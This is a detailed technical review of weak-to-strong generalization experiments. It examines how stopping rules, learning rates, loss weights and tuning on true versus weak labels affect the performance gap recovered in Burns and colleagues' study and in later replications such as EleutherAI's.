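With the confidence loss, the advantage of oracle stopping in the large-gap cases falls to about 5 points. This makes sense because students trained with this loss copy fewer of the supervisor's errors, so a good stopping rule has less damage to prevent. The confidence loss thus provides some of the benefit of oracle stopping without needing true labels during the run.

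Oracle stopping would therefore help the baseline more than the confidence loss. For the most extreme pair of models, naive finetuning recovers about 25% of the gap and the confidence loss nearly 80%. Adding 15 points to the baseline and 5 to the confidence loss would give roughly 40% and 85%, reducing the confidence loss's lead from about 55 points to about 45. This estimate is rough because the gains of 15 and 5 points describe large gaps in general, not this pair. But it suggests that the confidence loss would keep most of its lead if both methods stopped at the best possible point.

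On reward modeling, the researchers compared oracle stopping only with the end of training, so the paper doesn't show whether stopping based on weak labels would have achieved any of the 5-point gain. That gain is small in absolute terms, but naive finetuning usually recovers only about 10% of the gap on this task, so oracle stopping would raise the recovered share by about half.

The paper does not make this comparison for chess, but one result suggests what such a comparison might have shown. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes chose the right move less often than the same model did before any finetuning. A researcher with true labels could have seen this and kept the original model, which amounts to stopping at step zero. For those pairs, oracle stopping must therefore beat the fixed five epochs by at least the accuracy lost in training.

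### What happens during training

The training curves show where these gains come from. On reward modeling, the student's true accuracy typically rose throughout training when the supervisor and student were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

The fall happens during the student's first epoch, when it sees each example only once, so the student can't have memorized the examples through repetition. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student is learning its supervisor's errors as a general pattern, which is the kind of overfitting that held-out weak labels don't reveal.

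The language curves run for two epochs and include similar declines. Stopping on held-out weak labels may have helped, even though they contain the supervisor's errors, because students begin to memorize individual labels in the second epoch, and this can be detected with held-out weak labels. If so, weak-label stopping gains 5 points by avoiding memorization and misses the other 10 because the student has learned to reproduce the supervisor's errors. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

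Large gaps cause the most trouble even though larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors. A likely reason is that a very capable student could have correctly answered many of the questions its supervisor finds hard, so each error it learns to copy replaces a right answer. A student only slightly better than its supervisor would have missed many of those questions anyway.

The medians also don't show differences between datasets. Oh and colleagues describe early stopping as helpful on reward modeling and on a subset of the language tasks. The paper shows curves for eight language datasets, but the team used six of these for tuning, so most of the curves are not from held-out tasks. The medians for the stopping rules cover all 22 language datasets.

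By contrast, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes large, deep image classification networks that did best on new images after they had fitted all their training labels, including the wrong ones. Stopping early brought no visible benefit. The wrong labels in that work were unpredictable, whereas a weak supervisor's errors partly follow rules that a student can learn. This is probably why the stopping point matters more for students.

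### How much of the gain is luck

Oracle stopping in this comparison means choosing the step with the highest accuracy on the test set and reporting that accuracy. The researchers warn that some of these steps will have scored highest partly by chance. Taking a median over many models and datasets doesn't solve the problem, because selecting the highest score biases every result upward.

They don't report how many times they evaluated each student, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect. But the gains are easier to judge after converting them back to accuracy, using invented gaps of a plausible size:

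- If the gap is 10 points, a 5-point gain in PGR is half a point of accuracy. On a test of 5,000 questions, a single score near 65% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Differences between steps of one training run are less noisy than that, but luck could still account for a fair part of half a point.
- If the gap is 30 points, a 15-point gain in PGR is 4.5 points of accuracy. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large between versions of the same student, unless the test set is tiny.

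The 15-point gain for naive finetuning with large gaps is therefore the most reliable figure in the comparison, and the 5-point gain on reward modeling is the least reliable. The contrast between naive finetuning and the confidence loss should also be fairly reliable. If scores fluctuate by similar amounts under both losses, luck inflates both gains about equally and has little effect on the difference between them.

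The paper doesn't say whether the researchers took the strong ceiling at its best step or at the end of its training. If they took each student at its best step but the ceiling at the end, PGR would come out slightly too high, because only the student would have had the advantage of a chosen stopping point.

### Headline results and their stopping rules

Most of the paper's well-known results don't depend on oracle stopping:

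| Result | PGR | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Language, naive finetuning, smallest supervisor and largest student | About 25% | Weak labels |
| The same pair with the confidence loss | Nearly 80% | Weak labels |
| Chess, naive finetuning, small gaps | Can exceed 40% | Fixed at 5 epochs |
| Reward modeling, naive finetuning | About 10% | Fixed at 1 epoch |
| Reward modeling, generative finetuning | 10 to 20 points above naive | Fixed at 1 epoch |
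| Reward modeling, generative finetuning and oracle stopping | About 30–40% | True labels |

Generative finetuning is the extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences.

The rise in median PGR over the 22 datasets, from about 25% to nearly 80%, is the paper's most prominent finding. Burns and colleagues summarized it in OpenAI's announcement by saying that GPT-4, when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The students stopped training according to weak labels, so removing true labels from the stopping rule wouldn't lower either number. True labels may still have influenced α and the choice of method, but that is a separate problem.

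The size of the rise depends on the baseline. The paper's introduction reports that when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, naive finetuning typically recovers about half of the gap and the confidence loss recovers nearly 80%. Measured from "about half", the confidence loss adds roughly 30 points, instead of the 55 points measured from the 25% figure, which is for the smallest supervisor.

The 30–40% PGR on reward modeling relies on true labels, as Burns and colleagues state. They say it would make reward modeling competitive with the language and chess tasks. Without oracle stopping, the separate results suggest a PGR closer to 20–30%, with about 10% from naive finetuning and another 10 to 20 points from generative finetuning. Adding the usual 5 points for oracle stopping gives 25–35%, a little below the 30–40% they report for the combination. The difference could be rounding, or oracle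 stopping may help more after generative finetuning.

Later descriptions of this result are less specific. In the version Burns and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in 2024, the main text gives only the gain from generative finetuning. An appendix says that adding ground-truth early stopping makes the results competitive with the other tasks, but no longer gives a percentage. OpenAI's announcement lists "optimal early stopping" with bootstrapping among several approaches that show "signs of life", and doesn't mention that it requires true labels. Someone who read only the announcement could easily take it for a usable method. The conference paper is clearer, because it describes early stopping methods that work without an oracle as a promising direction for research.

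### Choices that the study did not compare

The paper reports results both with and without true labels only for stopping, not for α, the learning rate or the method. Any of those three could matter more than stopping.

The paper reports no results for different values of α, but its other results show that the published values weren't always best. The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, and it reduced accuracy on some datasets. Naive finetuning is the same as setting α to 0, so a researcher with true labels could have done better in those cases by turning the confidence loss off. The oracle advantage over the published values must be at least as large as these drops in accuracy, and it could be larger if another value works better still.

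Tuning α on true labels could have a very large advantage over tuning it on weak labels, because choosing α by agreement with weak labels tends to push it toward 0. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, an α of 0 gives a PGR of about 25% instead of nearly 80%. A fixed α chosen in advance would also avoid that loss, without needing true labels. EleutherAI later used a fixed α of 0.5 in its replication. In this setting, a sensible default may therefore be much safer than tuning on weak labels, whereas on the language tasks, using weak labels to decide when to stop training did better than training to the end.

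The learning rate is harder to assess, because the paper doesn't give one for its main finetuning runs. In the released code, Burns and colleagues use 0.00005 for the two smallest GPT-2 models and 0.00001 for all larger models. According to a comment in the code, these rates are "not particularly tuned", but according to an error message elsewhere, they were tuned for batches of 32 examples. By default, the student uses the same rate as the strong ceiling. A rate that suits training on true labels may be too high for weak labels, because a higher rate can make the student start learning its supervisor's errors sooner.

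That connection also means the gains from tuning different settings don't simply add up. A lower learning rate can have much the same effect as stopping earlier, so a researcher who has already chosen the best rate with true labels might gain less than 10 points from choosing the stopping point that way too. Or tuning both together might give much better results than tuning either one alone. Finding out would require training students at several learning rates and recording their accuracy on both true and weak labels throughout each run.

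As for the choice of method, the appendix describes about ten other ideas that the team tried, most of which gave little or no improvement. They include:

- training only on the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident in, which helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70–80%
- stronger penalties on large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
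- LoRA, which restricts finetuning to a small number of adjustable parameters and gave no improvement at any of the sizes they tried
- a loss designed for noisy labels
- averaging the student's weights over the course of training

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune all of these methods optimally and that some may work with better settings. The comparison between methods therefore partly reflects how much tuning each one received. A method that looked poor in a preliminary experiment may not have been tested with a well-chosen loss weight or stopping point.

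Each of the three methods that succeeded suits a different task. The confidence loss works on the language datasets but not on preference data. Bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, works on chess but helps only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Generative finetuning is the best method for reward modeling, and the researchers didn't test it on the other two tasks. They matched methods to tasks using true accuracy, often starting with linear probes because those experiments were much faster.

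The held-out language datasets somewhat reduce the risk that the confidence loss was picked by luck. Chess and reward modeling reduce it less because each is a single task, and testing on a held-out model can't show whether bootstrapping would also be the right choice for a new kind of problem. A supervisor without true labels would have to make that choice from experience with similar tasks whose answers people already know.

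## Learning rates, epochs and loss weights in later papers

Most researchers after Burns and colleagues copied their learning rates and loss weights from earlier work instead of measuring how much true labels help in choosing them. In a sample of six later papers, five use fixed settings to train their students. The sixth uses a grid search, which means training a student with every combination of candidate settings and keeping the best. The published scores of the simpler methods therefore probably owe little to oracle tuning of the learning rate or the number of epochs. But so few researchers varied these settings that there is also little evidence on how much they matter.

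### Where the settings came from

Two of the papers train small GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies how a student's accuracy and calibration depend on its supervisor. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares four loss functions. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) look for a way to predict, without labels, which supervisors will produce good students.

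Of the other three, one reports Oh and colleagues' experiments on artificial data and two propose new training methods. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains the student on its own answers to questions it can probably get right and on weak labels for the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAVEN, in which a student learns from several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each.

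| Paper | Learning rate | Epochs | Added weights or filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Fixed default | Fixed default (1) | None |
| Yao and colleagues | Fixed default | Fixed default (1) | None in the main comparison |
| Xue and colleagues, language models | Fixed default | Fixed default (1) | None for the student |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Fixed default | Fixed default (2) | Four fixed values, reason not stated |
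| Oh and colleagues | Fixed default | Fixed default | None |
| Jeon and colleagues | Grid search, type of labels not stated | Grid search, type of labels not stated | Grid search, type of labels not stated |

No paper in the table clearly tuned its students on true labels, and none clearly tuned them on weak labels either.

The first four papers all appear to use a learning rate of 0.00001 for the student, the default for larger models in Burns and colleagues' released code. A better rate may exist for any of these experiments, so fixed defaults can make a method look either better or worse than it is.

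At the same learning rate, "default" training can take five times as many updates in one paper as in another. Xue and colleagues train for one epoch and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for two, though both use the released code. The two preference papers both train for one epoch on 4,000 weak labels, but one uses batches of 32, which gives 125 updates, and the other uses batches of 16, which gives 250. In the selective method's experiments, two epochs on up to 10,000 labels take about 625 updates.

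Fixed defaults also contain some information from true labels. Both preference papers stop after one epoch to limit overfitting, which is known to help because earlier researchers saw true accuracy fall during longer runs. As with settings tuned on other datasets, this seems fair as long as the new task behaves like the old ones.

Xue and colleagues tuned their predictor of student performance on each dataset, which didn't affect the students or their PGR. The predictor uses only the two models' internal activations to estimate which patterns the student can learn and the supervisor can't, and they expect worse students where this set is larger. Computing the estimate requires a cutoff for which activations count and a regularization strength for each model. On the three datasets with fully finetuned language models, they tried up to 98 combinations of these settings and reported the one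 whose estimates correlated best with the students' true errors across 28 supervisors. This matters for anyone using the predictor to choose a supervisor, because it runs without labels but its settings were chosen using true labels. A poor choice of settings appears to do limited harm, since even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets.

### What changes when a setting changes

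In a sweep, the best result minus the default result is the oracle advantage over that default. The best result minus the worst is the most that tuning with weak labels could lose, because weak labels might select any setting in the sweep. Finding the actual loss requires knowing which setting they would have selected.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has the clearest sweep of epochs. In both the GPT-2 and Pythia families, the smallest model supervised three larger ones. The researchers then trained the students for more epochs to make them imitate their supervisors more closely, and accuracy fell in both families. The largest GPT-2 student lost its entire gain and ended below its supervisor's 90.95%, so its PGR became negative.

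The results appear only as curves, so the loss in PGR is hard to calculate exactly, but the supervisor's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. The ceiling can't exceed 100%, so the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is at most 9.05 points, and each point of accuracy lost lowers PGR by at least 11 percentage points. With the Pythia supervisor, which scores 92.45%, each point lost lowers PGR by at least 13 percentage points.

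One epoch was a good default among the lengths in this sweep, but training for less than one might have been better, as it often was in Burns and colleagues' reward modeling experiments with large gaps. Training for more epochs also lowered the students' calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Choosing the number of epochs by calibration would therefore have favored the less accurate students.

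For other comparisons, both differences can be calculated in PGR. In the table below, "best" means choosing the option with the highest true accuracy separately for each test (one combination of dataset and models), and "worst" means choosing the one with the lowest. The figures are average PGRs in percent, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Choice | Tests | Best | Default | Worst | Best − default | Best − worst |
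|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss on or off, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 6 | 34.3 | 31.8 (on) | 23.3 | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Confidence loss on or off, Jeon and colleagues | 11 | 27.4 | 21.4 (on) | 19.0 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Bootstrapping on or off, Jeon and colleagues | 11 | 26.6 | 21.3 (on) | 19.8 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| One of six losses, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 6 | 39.0 | 25.8 (naive) | 15.2 | 13.2 | 23.8 |
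| One of five ensemble schedules, Jeon and colleagues | 3 | 16.8 | 16.1 (RAVEN) | 9.5 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Dataset for training the filter, SciQ | 1 | 71.9 | 70.8 (ARC) | 62.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| Dataset for training the filter, BoolQ | 1 | 40.7 | 40.7 (ARC) | 37.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

The "best" column is somewhat too high because the highest of several scores is partly luck. The selective paper reports no error ranges. Its rounded accuracies suggest that its SciQ test has about 1,000 questions. If so, the standard error of one score near 90% is about 0.9 points, or about 10 percentage points of PGR when the supervisor is strong. The 9.4-point spread between filter datasets on SciQ could therefore be mostly noise.

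None of these comparisons varies the learning rate. Jeon and colleagues searched over several learning rates for the student but published only the results with the chosen settings.

### The confidence loss and its rivals

Comparing runs with and without the confidence loss is a coarse sweep of its weight α, since naive finetuning sets α to 0. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains 14-billion-parameter Qwen students on labels from either GPT-2 or a smaller Qwen model. The confidence loss helped on four of the six tests, made almost no difference on one, and reduced PGR from 3.9% to −10.8% on the last, which used BoolQ with labels from GPT-2. On BoolQ with labels from the smaller Qwen model, it raised PGR from 17.6% to 32.9%. The same value of α can therefore help or hurt on a single dataset, depending on which model produced the labels.

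If selecting for agreement with weak labels had turned off the confidence loss every time, average PGR in these six tests would have been 25.8%, which is 8.5 points below the best choice. Leaving the loss on every time would have been only 2.5 points below. But in the 11 classification tests that Jeon and colleagues ran, turning it off everywhere would have been better, since naive finetuning averages 25.1% and the confidence loss 21.4%. So a fixed α is not always safer than one chosen with weak labels, though it would have been much safer in Burns and colleagues' main language experiment.

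Some of the reversal comes from tests where the supervisor and the ceiling have similar accuracy. On one set of Amazon reviews, they are only 1.7 points apart, so the confidence loss lowers PGR from 52.6% to 27.4% even though accuracy falls by only 0.43 points. Such tests have a lot of influence on an average of PGRs.

The selective paper also includes three losses that change how much weight the student's own predictions get and two that change how its disagreement with the weak labels is measured. No loss is best on every test. Choosing the best one for each test with true labels gives an average of 39.0%, compared with 33.2% for the best single loss and 25.8% for naive finetuning. Knowing the best loss for each test therefore adds about 6 points here over knowing only which loss is best on average, though part of that gain is luck.

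That best single loss is reverse KL, which has no added weight to tune. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and its value depends on which set comes first. Ordinary training uses forward KL, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. Reverse KL puts the student's probabilities first, which reduces the penalty when the student gives little probability to some answers that its supervisor rates as plausible.

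Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 of their GPT-2 comparisons, averaged over three random seeds. Reverse KL was also the only one of five alternatives to beat naive finetuning in all six tests in the selective paper, where another team used larger students and trained for two epochs. Another of the five, a confidence loss whose weight is set automatically, averaged 20.5%, less than naive finetuning, so replacing a setting with an automatic rule doesn't help if the rule is poor.

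All four losses in Yao and colleagues' experiments had the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. This looks fair, but the losses don't train a student equally hard at the same learning rate. Suppose a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and its supervisor gives it 0.3. Cross-entropy pushes down the student's log-odds (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to the difference, 0.65. With reverse KL, the push is

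0.95 × 0.05 × (log-odds of 0.95 − log-odds of 0.3) = 0.0475 × 3.79 ≈ 0.18

When the student is confident and the supervisor disagrees, reverse KL's push toward the supervisor's label can be less than a third as strong as cross-entropy's. If the student is undecided at 0.5 and the supervisor gives 0.8, reverse KL's push is slightly stronger, 0.35 against 0.30. Under reverse KL, an undecided student therefore learns about as fast, but a confident one changes its answer much more slowly. Stopping naive finetuning early might have a similar effect, since students tend to learn the task before they learn their supervisor's errors. Some of reverse KL's advantage could disappear if each loss had its own best learning rate and stopping point, but the experiments don't test this.

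### Filters

The selective method needs more choices than any of these losses. A classifier estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to a question. Above a threshold of 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Below it, the student trains on a weak label that has been averaged with the labels of similar questions. The other three settings are:

- the weight of the classifier's own training loss, fixed at 1
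- the share of the original weak label in the average, fixed at 0.9
- a temperature that determines how strongly the most similar questions dominate, fixed at 0.1

The researchers used the same four values in every experiment instead of tuning them for each dataset. But the paper doesn't explain why it uses these values or report results for others, so readers can't tell whether they were a first guess or were chosen after trying others.

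Results should be fairly insensitive to the averaging, at least at this setting. With 90% of the original label kept, a weak label can change from "no" to "yes" only if it was already above 0.44. Yet adding this step alone raised PGR on SciQ from 44.8% to 63.1% with the smaller Qwen supervisor. Noise may account for part of the increase, and testing weights other than 0.9 would have helped to show how much.

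The threshold is riskier because it relies on a classifier trained on true labels from a different dataset, the ARC science questions. A real supervisor could also train the classifier on an easier task with known answers, but how well this works depends on how well the classifier transfers. The researchers measured transfer by how often the classifier gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, where guessing would give 50%. On the three datasets where they trained students, the rate was 89% for SciQ and 79–80% for BoolQ and CosmosQA. It was 64% on Winogrande, a harder commonsense test, and 48% on GSM8K's math problems.

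With a classifier that does no better than guessing, a threshold of 0.8 would select the student's answers almost arbitrarily. Someone with true labels would notice and turn the filter off, but others might not. The oracle advantage over the default could therefore be far larger on math than the 0 to 1 point in the table, though nobody trained a student on math.

### Ensembles and extra stages

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors during training. It first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, weighting the supervisors equally, and then updates the weights and the student together. The main tests use photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods, so the supervisors' accuracy varies a lot.

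They also tested what true labels would add to the choice of supervisor. Averaged over the three datasets and ten runs:

| Use of three supervisors | PGR |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10.4% |
| Only the supervisor with the highest true accuracy | 15.0% |
| Weights learned by RAVEN | 16.1% |

Using true labels to identify the best supervisor improved results by 4.6 points over equal weights, and RAVEN did slightly better without true labels. RAVEN's average rose to 19.3% with five or seven supervisors. The number of supervisors seems easy to set without labels, because adding more mostly helped until the improvement leveled off.

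RAVEN learns a weight for each supervisor. For a fixed student, its loss is the weighted sum of each supervisor's disagreement with the student, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the supervisor that agrees with the student most. The learning rate for the weights and the length of training determine how far the weights move toward that extreme. If the favored supervisor is a poor one, moving further makes the student worse.

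RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor, but it failed to do so more often when the supervisors' accuracy varied more. On the wildlife photographs, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 9.8 points in the failed cases and 7.1 in the successful ones. To explain why RAVEN usually succeeds, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined prediction is usually close to that of the best one.

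Some assumption like this is unavoidable. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that, for linear students trained with squared error, unlabeled data can't generally determine the right weights. They construct two possible truths consistent with the same inputs, two supervisors and trained students. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth and the reverse under the other.

In this example, the student's error is 2 with the best weights and 3 with the wrong one of the two pairs. Equal weights give 2.25 whichever pair is correct, and Li and Cai's theorem implies that no rule without true labels can guarantee a lower error. Equal weights, the neutral default, are therefore the best protection here, but a few true labels would allow a better choice. The number of labels needed doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. It depends on the noise and on how many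 comparisons between supervisors remain unresolved, which is at most the number of supervisors minus one.

Bootstrapping has several stages, so researchers must choose the intermediate models and how to train at each stage. Jeon and colleagues used one intermediate model and the same training setup for both stages. Compared with naive finetuning, bootstrapping did better on all three sets of unfamiliar images, but worse on ImageNet (a standard set of photographs) and in six of the seven text tests. Always using bootstrapping would have lost 5.3 points of PGR relative to choosing with true labels. There is no sweep of the intermediate model's size or of the stopping point at each stage, so the oracle advantage for those settings remains unknown.

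### Equal treatment of new methods and baselines

Jeon and colleagues report using the same rule to tune every baseline and their own method, RAVEN, but RAVEN had many more combinations of settings to search than naive finetuning. For image classification, RAVEN has four learning rates for the student, four for the supervisors' weights, three lengths for the first phase and four epoch counts, which makes 192 combinations. Naive finetuning uses only the student's learning rate and the epoch count, so the same ranges give 16. For text, RAVEN has 36 combinations and naive finetuning has 6.

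The larger search gave RAVEN more chances to find a setting that suits the task if the validation labels were true, but more chances to find one that copies label errors if they were weak. With weak labels, the validation loss could also be misleading if researchers compute it against the weighted supervisors, because a setting can lower that loss just by shifting weight to the supervisor that already agrees with the student.

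The results for one ensemble baseline suggest that tuning every method by the same procedure didn't give them equally good settings. The Bayesian method, which the researchers implemented themselves, has PGRs of −218% and −263% on familiar Amazon reviews, where its students are 3.4 and 4.5 points less accurate than their supervisors. Either the method doesn't suit the task or the search missed better settings. The text search also starts at 10 epochs, while most of the other papers train language models for one or two. RAVEN trains only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, which may tolerate longer training, but the search didn't test whether one epoch would have been better.

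The confidence loss did worse than naive finetuning in 7 of the 11 tests. Tuning with true labels should rarely choose a confidence loss that does clearly worse if α = 0 is among the candidates. The search may not have included α = 0, or the validation loss may have been a poor guide to accuracy.

The comparison in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is more unequal in data than in tuning. The selective method trains on true labels from ARC, which none of its six baselines receives. The paper also tests a version that trains on ARC in the same way but never uses the classifier to select labels. With the smaller Qwen supervisor, average PGR over the three datasets was 27.8% for naive finetuning, 42.4% for this version and 52.0% for the full method. The extra training alone therefore gives about 60% of the full method's improvement over naive finetuning. Giving the baselines the same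 ARC data would probably narrow the gap between them and the selective method more than retuning them would.

### Whether more settings mean more dependence on true labels

A method with more settings presumably needs true labels more, since each setting is another choice that could be wrong. Li and Cai's theorem supports this for ensembles, where more supervisors can mean more comparisons that only true labels can settle.

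Methods with more settings weren't consistently more sensitive to tuning in these experiments. Naive finetuning has the fewest settings, but a poor choice of epochs eliminated the largest GPT-2 student's gain. RAVEN has four settings in its search, yet using true labels to choose its schedule separately for each dataset would have added only 0.7 points. The default schedule may look better here than it would on new datasets, because the researchers presumably chose it after seeing results on these ones. In Burns and colleagues' comparison, the confidence loss added a setting but made the stopping point matter less.

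A method seems to depend more on true labels if its results change a lot with each setting, or if a default that works on one task fails on the next. By that standard, reverse KL looks the safest of the modified losses, since it has no extra settings to choose and improved on naive finetuning in two independent sets of experiments. The confidence loss and bootstrapping look riskier, because each helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Filters and ensembles are hard to judge, because researchers haven't published results comparing different thresholds for the filters or different learning rates for the supervisors' weights.

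Settling the question would take a full grid of settings for several methods, with one winner chosen by true labels and another by held-out weak labels. No published weak-to-strong study appears to have done this. The closest is Burns and colleagues' comparison of stopping rules, which varies only the stopping point. Anyone who already runs a grid search could add the comparison with little extra computation. Jeon and colleagues' image search took one to two days on a cluster of eight graphics cards, and scoring each trained student again with the other kind of label would have required no further training.

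## Replications tuned without true labels

Several teams have repeated weak-to-strong training with the student's settings fixed in advance, or with its stopping point chosen on weak labels. The students still usually beat their supervisors. Methods meant to increase the gain did much less well. One of these, the confidence loss, had raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the most extreme pair of models in the original study.

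### EleutherAI's procedure

In the main replication, EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B. The team used 25 language datasets, made up of the original 22, a second version of one of them, and two more. They trained every model with LoRA for 3 epochs in batches of 32. The learning rate was 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student on every dataset. The standard recipe included the confidence loss, with α fixed at 0.5.

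Only the student's stopping point varied with the dataset. The team kept the version of the student with the best ROC AUC on held-out weak labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, so random guessing gives 0.5. If a model scores three "yes" examples at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two "no" examples at 0.5 and 0.2, it orders five of the six yes-no pairs correctly, so its ROC AUC is 0.83.

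The "yes" examples in the validation set are the ones the supervisor labeled "yes". A student that separated the examples exactly as its supervisor did would score 1 no matter how many of those labels were wrong, so this stopping rule has the same bias as agreement with the supervisor.

EleutherAI also calculated PGR from ROC AUC, this time on true labels. Its PGRs aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because ROC AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a model uses to separate "yes" from "no". A student that predicts "yes" far too often can lose accuracy without any drop in ROC AUC.

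### Where the learning rates came from

The post doesn't explain its choice of learning rates. Two of its four authors later used the same two models at the same two rates in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which reports tuning the rates with true labels on Amazon reviews and BoolQ. The post's rates very likely came from the same search, in which case the replication wasn't entirely free of true labels.

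Tuning the rates on two datasets probably did little to inflate the results, because it can have fitted them to at most two of the datasets in the replication. For the rest, the rates were fixed defaults from other tasks. Mallen and Belrose also give one rate per model rather than one per pair of models, which suggests that they tuned each model while training it on true labels. If so, the rates suited the ceiling better than the student, and PGR may be slightly too low.

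### Results on 21 datasets

After excluding the four datasets on which all the models were nearly perfect, EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 remaining datasets. If each student had been equally likely to score above or below its supervisor, all 21 would be positive about once in two million attempts. Getting some gain therefore doesn't depend on choosing the stopping point with true labels, at least for this pair of models.

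The team's attempts to improve on it were mostly unsuccessful:

| Change | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss instead of cross-entropy | α = 0.5 | Better on 16 of 21 datasets |
| Entropy loss, which uses the student's predictions without rounding them | – | Not convincingly better than cross-entropy |
| Window loss, which skips examples the student is confident about | Cutoff at the weak labels' median confidence | Not convincingly better than cross-entropy |
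| Relabeling the training data with the student's answers and training a fresh copy | 2 rounds | No consistent gain |
| Using a probe instead of a finetuned student | 50 neighbors, or a penalty of 0.01 | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better |
| Dropping the weak labels that a probe disputes most | 10% of the data | Worse than standard training |
| Training the student on a probe's labels | As for the probes above | Worse than standard training |

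One kind of probe labels an example using the weak labels of the examples whose internal activations in the strong model are closest to its own. The other fits a logistic regression to those activations.

Repeated relabeling trains a second student on the first student's answers. A second student that copied those answers perfectly would do no worse than the first. But the answers are better training data than the supervisor's labels only if the first student is more accurate than the supervisor on the training examples themselves, and nobody could check that without true labels.

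### What the tests can detect

EleutherAI used two tests to compare the confidence loss with cross-entropy, both based on the difference between their scores on each dataset. The paired t-test compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. Its p-value was .135, so a loss with no average effect would produce a result at least this good 13.5% of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the drops, so one extreme dataset has less influence. Its p-value was .079. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of .05.

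Counting wins alone gives a more favorable result than the Wilcoxon test. If wins and losses were equally likely, the confidence loss would win on 16 or more of 21 datasets only 1.3% of the time. The tests disagree because the confidence loss had many small gains and a few larger setbacks. If the other five datasets were all setbacks, the Wilcoxon p-value implies that their average rank, when all 21 changes are ranked by size, was about 15, compared with about 10 for the gains. Someone with true labels could have avoided the setbacks by turning the confidence loss off on those five datasets, whereas tuning on weak labels would tend to turn it off on every dataset.

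With 21 datasets, the t-test can reliably detect only fairly large effects. For an 80% chance of a p-value below .05, the true average gain must be about 0.55 times the standard deviation of the differences. EleutherAI's result corresponds to about a quarter of a standard deviation, and detecting a true effect of that size would take about 100 datasets. For example, if the standard deviation were 20 points of PGR, the test would usually miss an average gain of 5 points but reliably detect one of 11 or more. A gain as large as the original one should have been obvious, but the test could easily miss a real, modest benefit.

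### Poor settings or small models

The added methods may have needed better settings, which tuning with true labels might have found, or the models may have been too small for the methods to help. For the confidence loss, the evidence favors model size as the explanation.

Burns and colleagues saw a large benefit from the confidence loss only when the gap in training compute was large. EleutherAI estimated where its own pair of models fell on that scale by assuming that training compute grows with the square of model size and that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. On those assumptions, the student had 256 times its supervisor's compute, and GPT-4 had about 60,000 times the student's. Burns and colleagues found little effect from the confidence loss in that range. The estimate is crude because developers often train recent small models on much more text than the first assumption implies.

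Published results for other small students are similar. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) studies properties such as privacy and performance on unfamiliar data in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Its students tended to get worse as the maximum value of α rose from 0 to 1. Tuning α with true labels would have brought them back to roughly the performance of naive finetuning, so better tuning couldn't have made the confidence loss useful there.

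Mallen and Belrose tested the confidence loss on EleutherAI's pair of models while studying how to divide a budget between cheap weak labels and expensive true ones. They used ROC AUC on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop the weak stage of training. At their two smallest training budgets, the best plan was to buy only weak labels, about 170 or 650. Accuracy at those budgets was 60% and 70% with ordinary training and 59% and 69% with the confidence loss, differences well within the error ranges of 2 to 3 points. Yao and colleagues found that the loss gave a slight improvement with GPT-2-scale models and an α of 0.2.

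Batch size may also be part of the problem. The original confidence loss rounds half of each batch to "yes", but a batch of eight from a balanced dataset often doesn't contain exactly four true "yes" answers. Even a student that ranked every example perfectly would get a wrong rounded target for about 14% of examples, compared with 7% in batches of 32. Mallen and Belrose call batch size an important hyperparameter for this loss and used eight, the largest size that fit in memory. Yao and colleagues kept α low because their batches were small. EleutherAI processed one example at a time but set the threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions, which should limit these errors.

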